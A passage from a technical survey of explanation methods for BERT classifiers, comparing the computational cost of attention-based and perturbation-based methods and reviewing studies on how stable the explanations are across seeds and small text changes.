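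Rollout adds very little computation to BERT's forward pass. Abnar and Zuidema give its computational complexity as O(d·n²), where *d* is the number of layers and *n* the number of tokens. This notation describes how the number of steps grows, ignoring constant factors. Their formula fits a calculation that follows only the [CLS] row down through the layers, which takes about 3 million multiplications for 512 tokens. Multiplying the full matrices takes about 1.5 billion, which is still only about 3 percent of the roughly 48 billion in BERT-base's forward pass.

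Flow is much slower and takes O(d²·n⁴) time. A text that is four times as long can take up to 4⁴ = 256 times as long to process, so if flow took one second on a 128-token text, it could take more than four minutes on a 512-token one. The formula is an upper limit, so the actual time may grow more slowly. But the network for 512 tokens has about 3 million connections, and the user has to solve a separate maximum-flow problem for each word.

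Chefer and colleagues left attention flow out of their tests "for computational reasons", and Deiseroth and colleagues call it unfeasible. Neither group reports a running time. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht did compute flow scores for full-length film reviews, so the method, though slow, can be run on texts of that length.

### Adding a backward pass

Grad-SAM needs a gradient for every attention weight, which doubles the storage. The backward pass also needs many of the intermediate results from the forward pass, so these have to stay in memory too. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the whole explanation takes about as much as three predictions.

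Deiseroth and colleagues object to the memory use of gradient methods, reporting that backpropagation, which computes the gradients, takes almost twice as much GPU memory as a forward pass. In their tests on large image-and-text models, Chefer and colleagues' gradient method needed more than 80 GB for a model with 34 billion parameters. AtMan stayed within 80 GB because it needs hardly more memory than a forward pass. On models that both methods could handle, AtMan took between one and three seconds to explain an image of 144 tokens, about ten times as long as the gradient method.

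BERT-base is far smaller than these models, so its gradients fit in the memory of an ordinary graphics card. There is therefore little reason to give up speed to save memory with BERT.

### Hundreds or thousands of passes

Leave-one-out takes more computation on longer texts, both because there are more words to remove and because each forward pass takes longer. Going from 128 to 512 tokens increases the total arithmetic about 17-fold. Masking whole sentences instead of words would reduce the number of passes but give a coarser explanation.

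LIME makes 5,000 altered copies by default, whatever the length of the text, so a longer text gets fewer copies per word. KernelSHAP's default is 2,048 copies plus two for each word. SHAP's partition method stops after 500 copies. If it has not reached single words by then, it divides each remaining phrase's score equally among its words.

The number of model passes needed to compute exact Shapley values doubles with every extra word. A 15-token sentence, the longest that Eggen and colleagues used, takes 32,768 passes, and a 20-word review takes 1,048,576.

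These passes can be expensive as well as slow. At the price Valdes Gonzalez reported for BERT, about 8 dollars per million requests, a LIME explanation with 5,000 copies costs 4 cents. Explaining a million predictions would cost 40,000 dollars, compared with 8 dollars for making them. An auditor can easily afford to explain a few hundred doubtful cases, but a company may not be able to afford an explanation for every prediction.

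### Fast attention code does not return the weights

The "one pass" in the table is slower than the pass most people run, because returning the weights requires the basic "eager" code. Hugging Face's Transformers library normally runs a faster routine called SDPA (scaled dot product attention). FlashAttention, another fast option, splits the calculation into small blocks that fit into the GPU's fastest memory. It discards each block's weights after adding the block's contribution to the output, so it never stores the complete matrix.

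According to Hugging Face's documentation when it added SDPA, a faster attention routine, to BERT, SDPA could not output attention weights, and the library would switch back to the "(slower) eager implementation" if a user asked for them. This narrows the gap in running time between attention and perturbation, because LIME can use SDPA for all its perturbed copies of the input. But reading attention would take longer than LIME only if a slow pass took hundreds or thousands of times as long as a fast one.

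Storing attention weights takes even more memory with newer encoders because they accept longer texts. ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, accepts up to 8,192 tokens, and its base version has 22 layers of 12 heads. Full attention matrices for one text of that length would take up 71 GB. About two-thirds of the layers attend only to nearby tokens, so most of the stored numbers would be zeros, but the remaining layers alone would need about 26 GB.

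The user can avoid storing the matrices by running the fast code, saving the vectors that enter each layer, and then calculating only the attention weights the explanation needs. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry do this for text-generating models in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025). In BERT-base, recalculating the last layer's [CLS] row for a 512-token text takes about 300 million multiplications, less than 1 percent of a forward pass. Rollout benefits less because it needs every row of every layer below the last.

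Attention methods also require access to the model's internals. Anyone who has downloaded BERT has this access, but a customer of an online service usually sees only the predictions. Perturbation works in both cases, although its scores are much coarser if the service returns a label without a probability. It also costs more when the service runs a large model. At the price Valdes Gonzalez reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5,000 altered copies would cost $3.

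### Measured times on BERT

The number of forward passes is a fair measure of arithmetic but a rough guide to waiting time, because a GPU can process many altered copies of the input together. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) timed LIME and SHAP on several classifiers against their own method, PLEX, which needs one forward pass and a small additional network. The times below are in seconds for one sentence, with a single figure for LIME and SHAP together. RoBERTa-large is a relative of BERT with 355 million parameters.

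| Words in sentence | Altered copies | LIME/SHAP on BERT-base | LIME/SHAP on RoBERTa-large | PLEX on BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 | 5.67 | 11.43 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 512 | 6.34 | 12.32 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 7.13 | 12.52 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 2,048 | 7.39 | 13.44 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 4,096 | 40.77 | 33.45 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 8,192 | 113 | 74.35 | 0.55 |

Perturbation took between 11 and about 200 times as long as PLEX on BERT-base. The researchers did not time attention, but reading raw attention takes one forward pass, as PLEX does, so on sentences this short it should take about as long as PLEX or less.

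The figures are less useful for predicting how long LIME will take on another machine. Increasing the number of copies from 256 to 2,048 added only 30 percent to the time on BERT-base, probably because the researchers also processed more copies at once, 128 instead of 16. Increasing the number from 2,048 to 8,192 made the run 15 times as long, although the arithmetic grew less than sixfold. With 8,192 copies, the larger model was also faster than BERT-base, despite needing more than three times as much arithmetic. Something other than arithmetic, such as a shortage of memory, must have slowed some of these runs.

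With a fixed number of perturbed copies of a text, the computation LIME needs grows roughly in proportion to the text's length when the text is short. Only exact Shapley values need exponentially more computation as length increases. Rahulamathavan and colleagues conclude that the computation for LIME and SHAP grows exponentially with sentence length, but their measurements can't establish this because they chose to use more copies for longer sentences.

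### Is attention analysis the expensive option?

Researchers who compare how much computation explanation methods need usually describe methods other than attention analysis as expensive, though attention analysis is sometimes described that way too. Chefer and colleagues call perturbation computationally expensive and say that Shapley methods have a large computational complexity. Cohen-Wang and colleagues turned to attention weights because removing words repeatedly took too much computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which uses attention to explain the output of a model that reads images, states that extracting the weights adds "negligible overhead" because the model computes them anyway. The extra arithmetic is negligible, but software that uses fast attention code may have to switch to slower code to return the weights.

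None of these works reports a measurement in which reading BERT's attention weights costs more than perturbation. The nearest evidence for the claim concerns rollout on a much larger model. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, had Llama 3.1-8B, a text-generating model with 8 billion parameters, summarise 70 news articles of 173 to 3,936 tokens. They measured peak memory and the number of tokens generated per second:

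| Method | Peak memory (GB) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16.1 | 7.46 |
| Rollout | 42.6 | 3.04 |
| AttnLRP | 24.1 | 3.49 |
| AtMan | 16.3 | 1.66 |
| MACS | 18.0 | 5.69 |

Rollout needed about 2.65 times as much memory as the model alone. The paper gives the increase as 62 percent because it divides by the higher figure instead of the lower one. The averages for rollout and AtMan leave out runs that ran out of memory or took too long, so the table understates the memory and time these methods need on long articles.

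Rollout uses most of its memory to store attention matrices. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so an article of 3,936 tokens produces about 16 billion attention weights. Stored as two-byte numbers, they take up 32 GB, about 200 times as much as BERT-base's attention weights for its longest input.

Even here, AtMan was slower than rollout, generating about half as many tokens per second because it perturbs the model once per input token. The fastest method, MACS, also relies on attention alone. For each input word, it takes the highest weight that any head in a layer gives to that word from the token being generated. It adds a small constant to each of these maximums, so that a single low value doesn't reduce the score to almost zero, and then multiplies them across the layers. MACS needs only one row of attention weights from each head, which saves most of the memory that rollout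 uses.

People who call attention analysis expensive may be counting things other than computation, such as human time. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each of BERT-base's 144 heads would need 72 minutes for a single text. Studying what heads do can take this kind of time, but a fixed recipe such as averaging the last layer avoids it.

Searching for a good way to turn attention weights into an explanation also takes computation. Mylonas and colleagues' program replaces each token in turn, which needs about as many forward passes as leave-one-out. An attention explanation chosen this way therefore saves no computation over leave-one-out, which the user could have computed from the same passes.

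Retraining the classifier with different seeds to see whether the explanations stay the same can take far more computation than any explanation in the table except exact Shapley values. The film-review dataset SST-2 has about 67,000 training examples, so fine-tuning BERT on it for three epochs takes about 200,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing ten seeds takes about 2 million of each. Testing whether LIME's scores survive a change of seed would also require training the same ten classifiers, and then running LIME on each one.

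### Learning to predict the scores

Several groups have tried to get perturbation scores without repeating the passes for every new text. They run the perturbations on a set of training texts and fit a small model that predicts the results.

PLEX does this with BERT's final vectors. A small network shortens the [CLS] vector and each word's vector from 768 numbers to 64, and the cosine similarity between the two shortened vectors is the word's score. Rahulamathavan and colleagues trained the network to reproduce LIME or SHAP scores on 400 sentences per class. For each classifier, the LIME scores took about an hour to compute, the SHAP scores took about three, and training took about six more. By their timings, PLEX saves 5 seconds per explanation compared with LIME at 256 copies and 40 seconds at 4,096 copies. It would therefore make up the seven hours of preparation with LIME after about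 4,900 explanations at 256 copies, or 630 at 4,096. The user has to repeat the preparation for every new classifier.

The researchers report that PLEX reduces computation by four orders of magnitude. This figure follows from the number of copies they gave LIME. With 8,192 copies, LIME needed 22,294 billion operations and PLEX needed 2.72 billion, a ratio of almost exactly 8,192. Compared with LIME at 256 copies, PLEX reduces computation by a factor of 256.

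The speed comes with a loss of accuracy. On the emotion classifier, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80 percent of the time, but their top three words overlapped by only about 50 percent. *PFLex* (2025), a variant by the same researchers, reports over 90 percent agreement with LIME on the highest-scoring tenth of words, but only about 60 percent over all words. Removing LIME's top word from each text reduced the emotion classifier's accuracy from 93 percent to 20 percent, while removing PFLex's top word reduced it to 34 percent. PLEX and PFLex also copy any mistakes in the scores they learn from, including those caused by LIME's strange altered texts.

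Cohen-Wang and colleagues use attention weights as the input to their predictor. Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient and adds up the weighted attention:

sⱼ = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ aₗₕ(j)

Here aₗₕ(j) is the average attention that head *h* in layer *l* gives to word *j* while the model generates a sentence, and θₗₕ is the head's coefficient. To learn the coefficients, the researchers made 32 altered versions of each of 2,000 texts, hiding each token with probability one half. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how the probability of the original sentence changed. The fitting took about 64,000 forward passes, but the user has to do it only once per model.

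After that, explaining a new sentence took less than half as long as a forward pass and less than an eighth as long as a backward pass on Llama 3.1-8B, even when the software had to recalculate the attention weights. The comparison method fitted a new linear model to each text, as LIME does, and needed at least 32 forward passes to perform about as well. AT2 saves enough computation to make up for its preparation after about 2,000 explanations compared with that minimum, and would do so after 13 compared with LIME's default of 5,000 copies.

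AT2 also did better than a plain average of the heads, which predicted the effects of hiding words poorly in one model, Phi-3.5-mini. The coefficients worked about as well when learned from general instructions as when learned from the task itself. This suggests that some heads consistently predict these effects better than others, and that equal averaging loses much of the information in the weights.

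Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 only on text-generating models. A version for a BERT-base classifier would need 144 coefficients, one for each head's [CLS] row. At the price above, 64,000 forward passes through BERT would cost about 50 cents. But when a word's information reaches [CLS] through other positions, the [CLS] rows would capture only part of its path.

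## How much the explanations change between runs

An explanation of a BERT prediction can change because the explanation method draws random samples, because someone retrained the classifier with another seed, or because the text changed slightly. Attention weights change only for the last two reasons, since the same model and text give the same weights in normal use. LIME and sampled SHAP change for all three.

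| Method | Same model and text | Model retrained with another seed | Slightly altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, rollout | Same, apart from rounding | Changes | Changes |
| Gradients, LRP, leave-one-out | Same, apart from rounding | Changes | Changes |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Changes | Changes | Changes |

If the model and the text stay the same, so does the prediction, and any difference between explanations comes from the explanation method. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) therefore calls LIME stable when repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal explanations.

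Retraining produces a different model, which may rely on different words. For example, two classifiers may both label the review "dull and slow" as negative, but one relies mainly on "dull" and the other on "slow". Faithful explanations of the two should differ, and an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong for at least one of them. The user can check by masking "dull" in both. If the probability of "negative" falls by 0.40 in one classifier and by 0.05 in the other, the models differ in how much they rely on that word.

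Some researchers hold that two models with the same output for every input should have the same explanation. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) note the objection that different procedures can reach the same answer, but they still see a problem when many equally accurate models give different explanations, because there is no reason to prefer one. If an automated system judged a legal case, the explanation given to the defendant would depend partly on an arbitrary seed. That explanation might accurately describe the model in use without showing that the training data and method generally lead to that reasoning.

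A small change in the text, such as replacing a word with a synonym, may keep the meaning the same for a reader and still change how BERT processes the sentence. A change in the explanation is a fault in the explanation method only if it is much larger than the change in how the classifier uses the words.

### Sampling noise in SHAP and LIME

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured SHAP's sampling noise on two fine-tuned BERT-base classifiers. One labelled restaurant reviews from Yelp as positive or negative, and the other judged whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset). They explained 500 texts from each dataset five times, changing only the seed of the sampler. The table gives the average rank correlation (Spearman's) between two runs and the number of words that their top fives had in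 common:

| Method | Yelp: correlation | Yelp: shared top five | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: correlation | MNLI: shared top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 copies | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 copies | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 copies | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 copies | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 4.08 |
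| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 | 0.75 | 3.54 |

KernelSHAP's default number of copies is close to the 2,000 in the third row. At that setting, someone who explains a restaurant review twice should expect about half of the top five words to change. Yang and colleagues used a different library, Captum, and replaced missing words with padding tokens, so the exact figures may differ in SHAP's own software.

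Shapley sampling, the last row, draws random orders of the words and adds the words one at a time, running the classifier after each. Its rankings as a whole were the most stable on Yelp, but KernelSHAP with 8,000 copies agreed better on the top five in both datasets. Anyone who plans to show only a few words should therefore measure the agreement on those words, and also compare it with the overlap expected by chance. Two random top fives from a 30-token text share 5 × 5 / 30 = 0.83 words on average, so an overlap of 0.97 can be little better than chance.

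The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so adding copies reduces it slowly. Suppose the true scores of "dull" and "slow" are 0.10 and 0.08, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between the estimates then has a standard deviation of 0.028, so the two words are in the wrong order in about 24 percent of runs. Using four times as many copies would halve the standard deviations and reduce this to about 8 percent.

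Explanations are less stable for longer texts, and Yang and colleagues saw a clear drop in stability even at 20 tokens. They suggest this is because single words and short phrases can have a large effect on the label, and a fixed number of copies covers a smaller share of the possible phrases in a long text. They also warn against measuring stability by the average squared difference between scores, which can be small even when the order of the scores changes between runs. With 25 copies on Yelp, this difference rounded to 0.00, although the two rankings were almost unrelated.

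In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) tested LIME on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They kept the model and text fixed, varied the number of altered copies of the text from 1,000 to 7,000, and compared each explanation with the one LIME gave at its default of 5,000. Similarity averaged 82 and 84 percent on two datasets and 71.5 percent on full film reviews, which fits their finding that explanations vary more for longer texts. On the film reviews, small changes in the number of copies changed the explanations a lot when there were fewer than about 4,000. The averages include runs with only 1,000 copies, so two runs at the default setting would probably differ less.

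*Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022) is more favourable to LIME in text classification. In a simulation, the equations that LIME solves to fit its linear model had a small condition number, which means that small errors in the data lead to only small errors in the solution. This result does not measure how much the data differ between two random samples of copies, which is the noise that matters when a user runs LIME twice.

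*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends fixing the sampler's seed to make LIME's output repeatable. The output still depends on an arbitrary seed, so this hides the error without reducing it. *S-LIME* (2021) instead uses a statistical test to decide how many samples each explanation needs. In its example, which uses tabular medical data, 100 runs of LIME with 1,000 samples each agreed on only three of the top five features.

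Yang and colleagues' remedy is a BERT-based network trained on 5,000 or more texts to predict Shapley values. It takes less than 0.05 seconds per text and has no sampling noise. But it makes the same errors in every run, so repeating the explanation can no longer reveal them.

### Retraining BERT with another seed

Before comparing explanations across seeds, the user has to check that each training run worked, because an explanation of a failed run describes a classifier that has learned nothing useful. In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) studied failed runs of BERT-large that were no more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

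Mosbach and colleagues found that whether training fails depends more on the number of training steps than on the size of the training set, which other researchers had blamed. They cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and trained with 25 seeds. Many more runs failed when they kept to three passes through the data, but almost none did when they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset. In failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers had become so small that those layers barely learned. The remedy is to make smaller weight updates early in training, or to train for longer at a lower learning rate. Mosbach and colleagues saw no such instability in BERT-base, so failed training is unlikely to explain why its heatmaps change.

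Changing the seed can also change the predictions for individual texts while accuracy stays the same. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) says most studies of seeds overlook this. It cites a survey of 85 language-processing papers in which more than half used seeds in a risky way, and 24 used a single fixed seed.

Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, tested explanations directly. They fine-tuned BERT-base on four sentiment datasets, training each classifier twice with different starting values. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the word scores from the two models:

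| Dataset | Gradient sensitivity | Gradient × input | LRP | Attention tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-5) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Tweets (SemEval) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant reviews (Yelp-5) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Gradient sensitivity is the size of the input gradient, and gradient × input multiplies that gradient by the word's input vector. Attention tracing starts with a total score of 1 and passes it down through the layers in proportion to the attention weights. It resembles rollout but leaves out the residual connection.

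Attention tracing was the least stable method on every dataset, though its correlations were only 0.02 to 0.10 below those for gradient sensitivity. Because each dataset had only one pair of models, some of these gaps could be due to chance. All four methods were less stable on the two datasets with long texts.

Attention tracing did much worse in a test of faithfulness. Wu and Ong deleted words in order of their scores and recorded how the classifier's accuracy fell. Accuracy fell in similar ways for the gradient methods and LRP, but deleting words by attention tracing was little better than deleting them at random. Its five highest-scoring words on tweets included "in" and "to". A correlation of 0.81 between seeds is therefore not evidence that an explanation is right, since scoring each word by its number of letters would give a correlation of 1 without explaining the predictions.

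Wu and Ong also compared the scores of the same words across the four datasets and found strong correlations for every method, even attention tracing. They suggest that what BERT learns carries over between similar tasks. Another possible reason is that all the classifiers started from the same pre-trained BERT and fine-tuning left many of its attention patterns in place.

Agreement can be far lower on other tasks. Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT-base, 200 times to separate news from opinion articles. They selected the 100 models with the closest accuracies, which ranged from 95.0 to 95.7 percent, and explained two short news texts with a form of LRP. The correlation between explanations from different models was 0.13 for one text and 0.38 for the other. In one news article, the explanations for two models highlighted mainly punctuation and conjunctions,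 while those for a third highlighted political actors such as "government" and "European Union".

Bogaert and colleagues also trained a simpler classifier, a logistic regression on 19 features of the text, such as the share of adjectives. It always reached the same solution, so its explanation did not vary, but its accuracy was only 88.9 percent.

Wu and Ong found correlations of at least 0.79 for LRP, so the choice of method alone cannot explain the low figures. The studies used different versions of LRP, and Wu and Ong ignored whether a word counted for or against the label. But the task probably matters too, because a few strong words often decide the sentiment of a review, whereas the signs that an article is opinion are spread over the whole text.

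Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested this idea with 200 seeds per task. They measured how well each model's word scores correlate with the average scores of all the others:

MCWME = (1/m) Σᵢ corr(eᵢ, ē₋ᵢ)

Here *m* is the number of models, eᵢ is the list of word scores from model *i*, and ē₋ᵢ is the average of the other models' lists. MCWME stands for "mean correlation with mean explanation". Averaging cancels out much of the variation, so MCWME is higher than the correlation between two individual models. If every pair of models has a correlation of *r*, MCWME is roughly √r when there are many models. An MCWME of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between two models, and Bogaert and colleagues' correlation of 0.13 corresponds to an MCWME of about 0.36.

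In the simplest task, the researchers trained RoBERTa to distinguish ten-word sentences containing "John" from the same sentences with "James" instead. Every model they kept was 100 percent accurate, and the LRP explanations were almost perfectly stable. Shuffling the words lowered the stability slightly. When they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the class, MCWME for that class fell to about 0.7. A heatmap can only shade words in the text, and these sentences contained no word that identified their class.

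Stability differed more between real tasks. It was significantly different between the task with astrophysics and mathematics abstracts, where the vocabulary reveals the subject, and the task with news and opinion articles. The texts also differed in length and language, so vocabulary may not be the only reason.

Explanations from gradients and LIME also change with the seed. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained older networks (convolutional and recurrent) with ten seeds each. On average, 40 to 60 percent of the most important words differed between seeds, and attention, gradients and LIME showed similar patterns. Since the three methods compute their scores in very different ways, this suggests that the models themselves had changed. They proposed keeping a running average of the network's parameters during training, which reduced the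 variation in accuracy between seeds by 72 percent on average.

Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens can also make explanations more stable, although it doesn't show which words in a sentence mattered. *More Than Words* (2021) used SHAP to rank the sentences in film reviews for two BERT classifiers with different starting values. The two classifiers had the same top quarter of sentences in 53 percent of cases. Across four BERT-type models and three datasets, sentence scores were more stable than token scores in 8 of 12 combinations.

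### Attention heads in models trained from scratch

In each of these BERT studies, every run retrained the same pre-trained network, so each head started with the same parameters. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, instead trained whole networks from scratch with different seeds. They used GPT-like models, which generate text and let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They tested 26 designs with 2 to 12 layers and trained each one 50 times (5 times for the 12-layer models).

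A head's number means nothing in a network trained from scratch, because the same role can fall to a different head. Bali and colleagues therefore matched each head *h* in one model with the most similar head in the same layer of every other model:

S(h) = (1/(N − 1)) Σₙ maxⱼ sim(h, j)

where *N* is the number of models, *n* runs over the other models and *j* over the heads in the same layer of model *n*. The similarity is the cosine between two heads' attention matrices, averaged over 100 prompts.

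In an eight-layer model, stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was 40 to 80 percent of the way through the network, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. A score of 0.70 is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because each head is compared with its best match. In addition, no token in these models attends to later ones, so all heads have zeros in the same places, which makes even unrelated heads more similar.

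Weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters during training, made the heads in the deeper models considerably more stable with almost no change in the quality of the models' predictions. The vectors passed along by the residual connections were more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for those vectors, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Unstable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions in later layers, though the correlations were small and noisy.

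The pattern may not carry over to BERT, which reads in both directions and has a different pre-training task. If it does, BERT's middle layers would be the riskiest place to look for heads with a fixed role. The head that Clark and colleagues found linking objects to verbs is in layer 8 of 12. Researchers who start fine-tuning from the same published BERT can expect to find that head there at the start, but a BERT pre-trained from another seed might not have it in the same place.

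### Small changes to the text

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, measured how much attention weights change when the input changes slightly. They took the weights from a separate attention layer added on top of BERT, not from BERT's own 144 heads. They also tested different seeds, using a recurrent network instead of BERT, in the style of Wiegreffe and Pinter's eight-seed test of 2019.

They compared the weights before and after each change by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of weights are identical:

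JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.69. If the weights on three words change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), which swaps the most and least important words, the divergence is 0.25. These are the results for BERT, where the noise is a small random change to one token's input vector and the F1 scores measure accuracy:

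| Measure | Emotions in tweets | Film-review sentences (SST) | Hate speech | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention: JSD after noise | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Ordinary attention: JSD after one synonym | 0.628 | 0.315 | 0.491 | 0.585 |
| Ordinary attention: F1 | 0.721 | 0.912 | 0.493 | 0.845 |
| SEAT: F1 | 0.716 | 0.907 | 0.555 | 0.847 |

Noise hardly changed the attention weights, but replacing one word with its closest synonym changed them more than swapping the top and bottom words in the example. The predictions also changed, so the new heatmap may partly reflect a real change in the classifier's behavior.

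SEAT ("stable and explainable attention") trains new weights w̃ to replace the ordinary weights *w*. It minimises the average over the training texts of

D₁(y(w̃), y(w)) + λ₂ L(w, w̃) + λ₁ max D₂(y(w̃), y(w̃ + δ))

where *y* is the classifier's output and D₁ and D₂ measure the difference between two outputs. The first term keeps the predictions close to the original ones. L keeps the most heavily weighted words the same. The last term finds the small change δ to the weights that alters the output most, and penalises that effect. λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms.

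With SEAT, the divergence was about 0.00001 or less on all four datasets, for both noise and synonyms, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. But the last term rewards a classifier whose output barely changes when its attention changes slightly, and taken too far, this would make the weights irrelevant to the prediction. Hu and colleagues have some evidence that it did not go that far. On their measure of how much the output changes when the highest-scoring words are removed, SEAT scored 0.497 on SST and ordinary attention scored 0.003. Because SEAT changes the classifier, it cannot stabilize heatmaps from a BERT model already in use.

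An attacker can also search for small changes to a text that alter its explanation. Burger and colleagues wrote a program that replaces words LIME ranks as unimportant with near-synonyms, while keeping the prediction the same. In a description of medical symptoms, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking. A deliberate search finds worse cases than users normally see, and some of the movement may be LIME's sampling noise.

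Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, compared six methods on five models, from TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge. For robustness, they changed the text and averaged the resulting differences in the words' scores, so lower is better. For consistency, higher is better. These are the results for BERT-base:

| Method | Robustness, film reviews | Robustness, tweets | Consistency, film reviews | Consistency, tweets |
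|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.0023 | 0.0019 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| LIME | 0.0058 | 0.0049 | 0.9741 | 0.8425 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0161 | 0.0123 | −0.9677 | −0.8556 |
| SHAP | 0.0387 | 0.0301 | 0.9368 | 0.8598 |
| Gradient × input | 0.1546 | 0.1258 | 0.9447 | 0.7759 |
| LRP | 0.5431 | 0.4895 | 0.9642 | 0.8901 |

Attention had the best robustness score on all five models, but methods that give words small scores do better on this measure. Attention weights over a 250-word review average 1/250 = 0.004, and their average change cannot exceed 0.008 even if all the attention moves to other words. If Mersha and colleagues used weights on this scale, a change of 0.0023 is more than half of the average weight. For a 15-word tweet, a change of 0.0019 would be about 3 percent of the average weight of 0.067. Attention may therefore be stable on the tweets and quite unstable on the reviews.

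The consistency scores are even harder to use. For each text, Mersha and colleagues measured the distance between the attention weights of two models with different seeds, and the distance between the models' explanations. Consistency is the rank correlation between the two distances across the texts. When the explanation is itself attention, the measure compares attention with attention, so a score of 0.9999 is almost guaranteed. High scores for the other methods don't show stability either. If the distances between attention weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for three texts and the distances between explanations are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, consistency is a perfect 1, although the explanations differ greatly.

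### Measuring stability before showing a heatmap

The checks a user needs depend on the claim the heatmap is meant to support. To explain one prediction by one model in use, a user needs steps 1, 3 and 4 below. To support a claim about how BERT handles a task, the user also needs step 2, which takes by far the most computation.

1. **Repeat the explanation on the same model and text.** For attention, two runs are enough to confirm that dropout is off. For LIME or SHAP, use at least five sampler seeds, and compute the rank correlation and the overlap between the top words. Increase the number of copies until the words in the heatmap stop changing.
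2. **Retrain with at least five to ten seeds.** Discard failed runs and keep models whose accuracies do not differ significantly. On a test set of 1,000 articles, Bogaert and colleagues treated 95.0 and 95.7 percent as equal. Then choose texts that all the models label the same way and compute MCWME for each class separately.
3. **Change the text slightly.** Replace a few low-scoring words with synonyms, one at a time, and set aside the cases where the predicted probability moves noticeably. Compare the rankings, not the raw scores.
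4. **Compare with explanations that should fail.** Work out how much overlap random scores would give for a text of the same length. Then explain an untrained copy of the model, as *More Than Words* did. If the heatmap looks much the same as for the trained model, it is stable for the wrong reason.
5. **Show the variation.** Give each word's average score and its range over the runs, or shade only the words that stay near the top. If "dull" is among the top three words for all ten models and "plot" for only two, the heatmap should shade "dull" and leave "plot" blank.

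## The dispute over whether attention explains predictions

In 2019 three groups of researchers tested whether attention weights explain predictions, starting a dispute that continues today. They mostly tested recurrent networks, which read a text one word after another, or convolutional networks, which combine each word with its close neighbours. The attention they tested came from a single layer just before the classifier. They did not test BERT, which has 144 attention heads spread over 12 layers.

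Their results still influence how people judge BERT heatmaps. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that people still widely use attention weights to debug models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question contested.

In a typical network from the dispute, an encoder turns the words of a text into vectors, one per word, which researchers call hidden states. The attention layer gives each hidden state hₜ a weight αₜ, and the weights add up to 1. For a positive/negative classifier, the probability of "positive" is

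p = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

where θ is a learned vector and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The most common encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. Each of its hidden states can contain information from the whole text, like the vectors in BERT's later layers.

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to a different prediction. They found that a BiLSTM's attention weights often met neither condition.

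### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace trained networks to classify texts, answer questions and compare pairs of sentences. For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. They also tried a much simpler "averaging" encoder that processes each word separately, so that its hidden states can't mix words. The table shows the mean correlation between attention and each of the other measures, with a range where the figure differs between labels:

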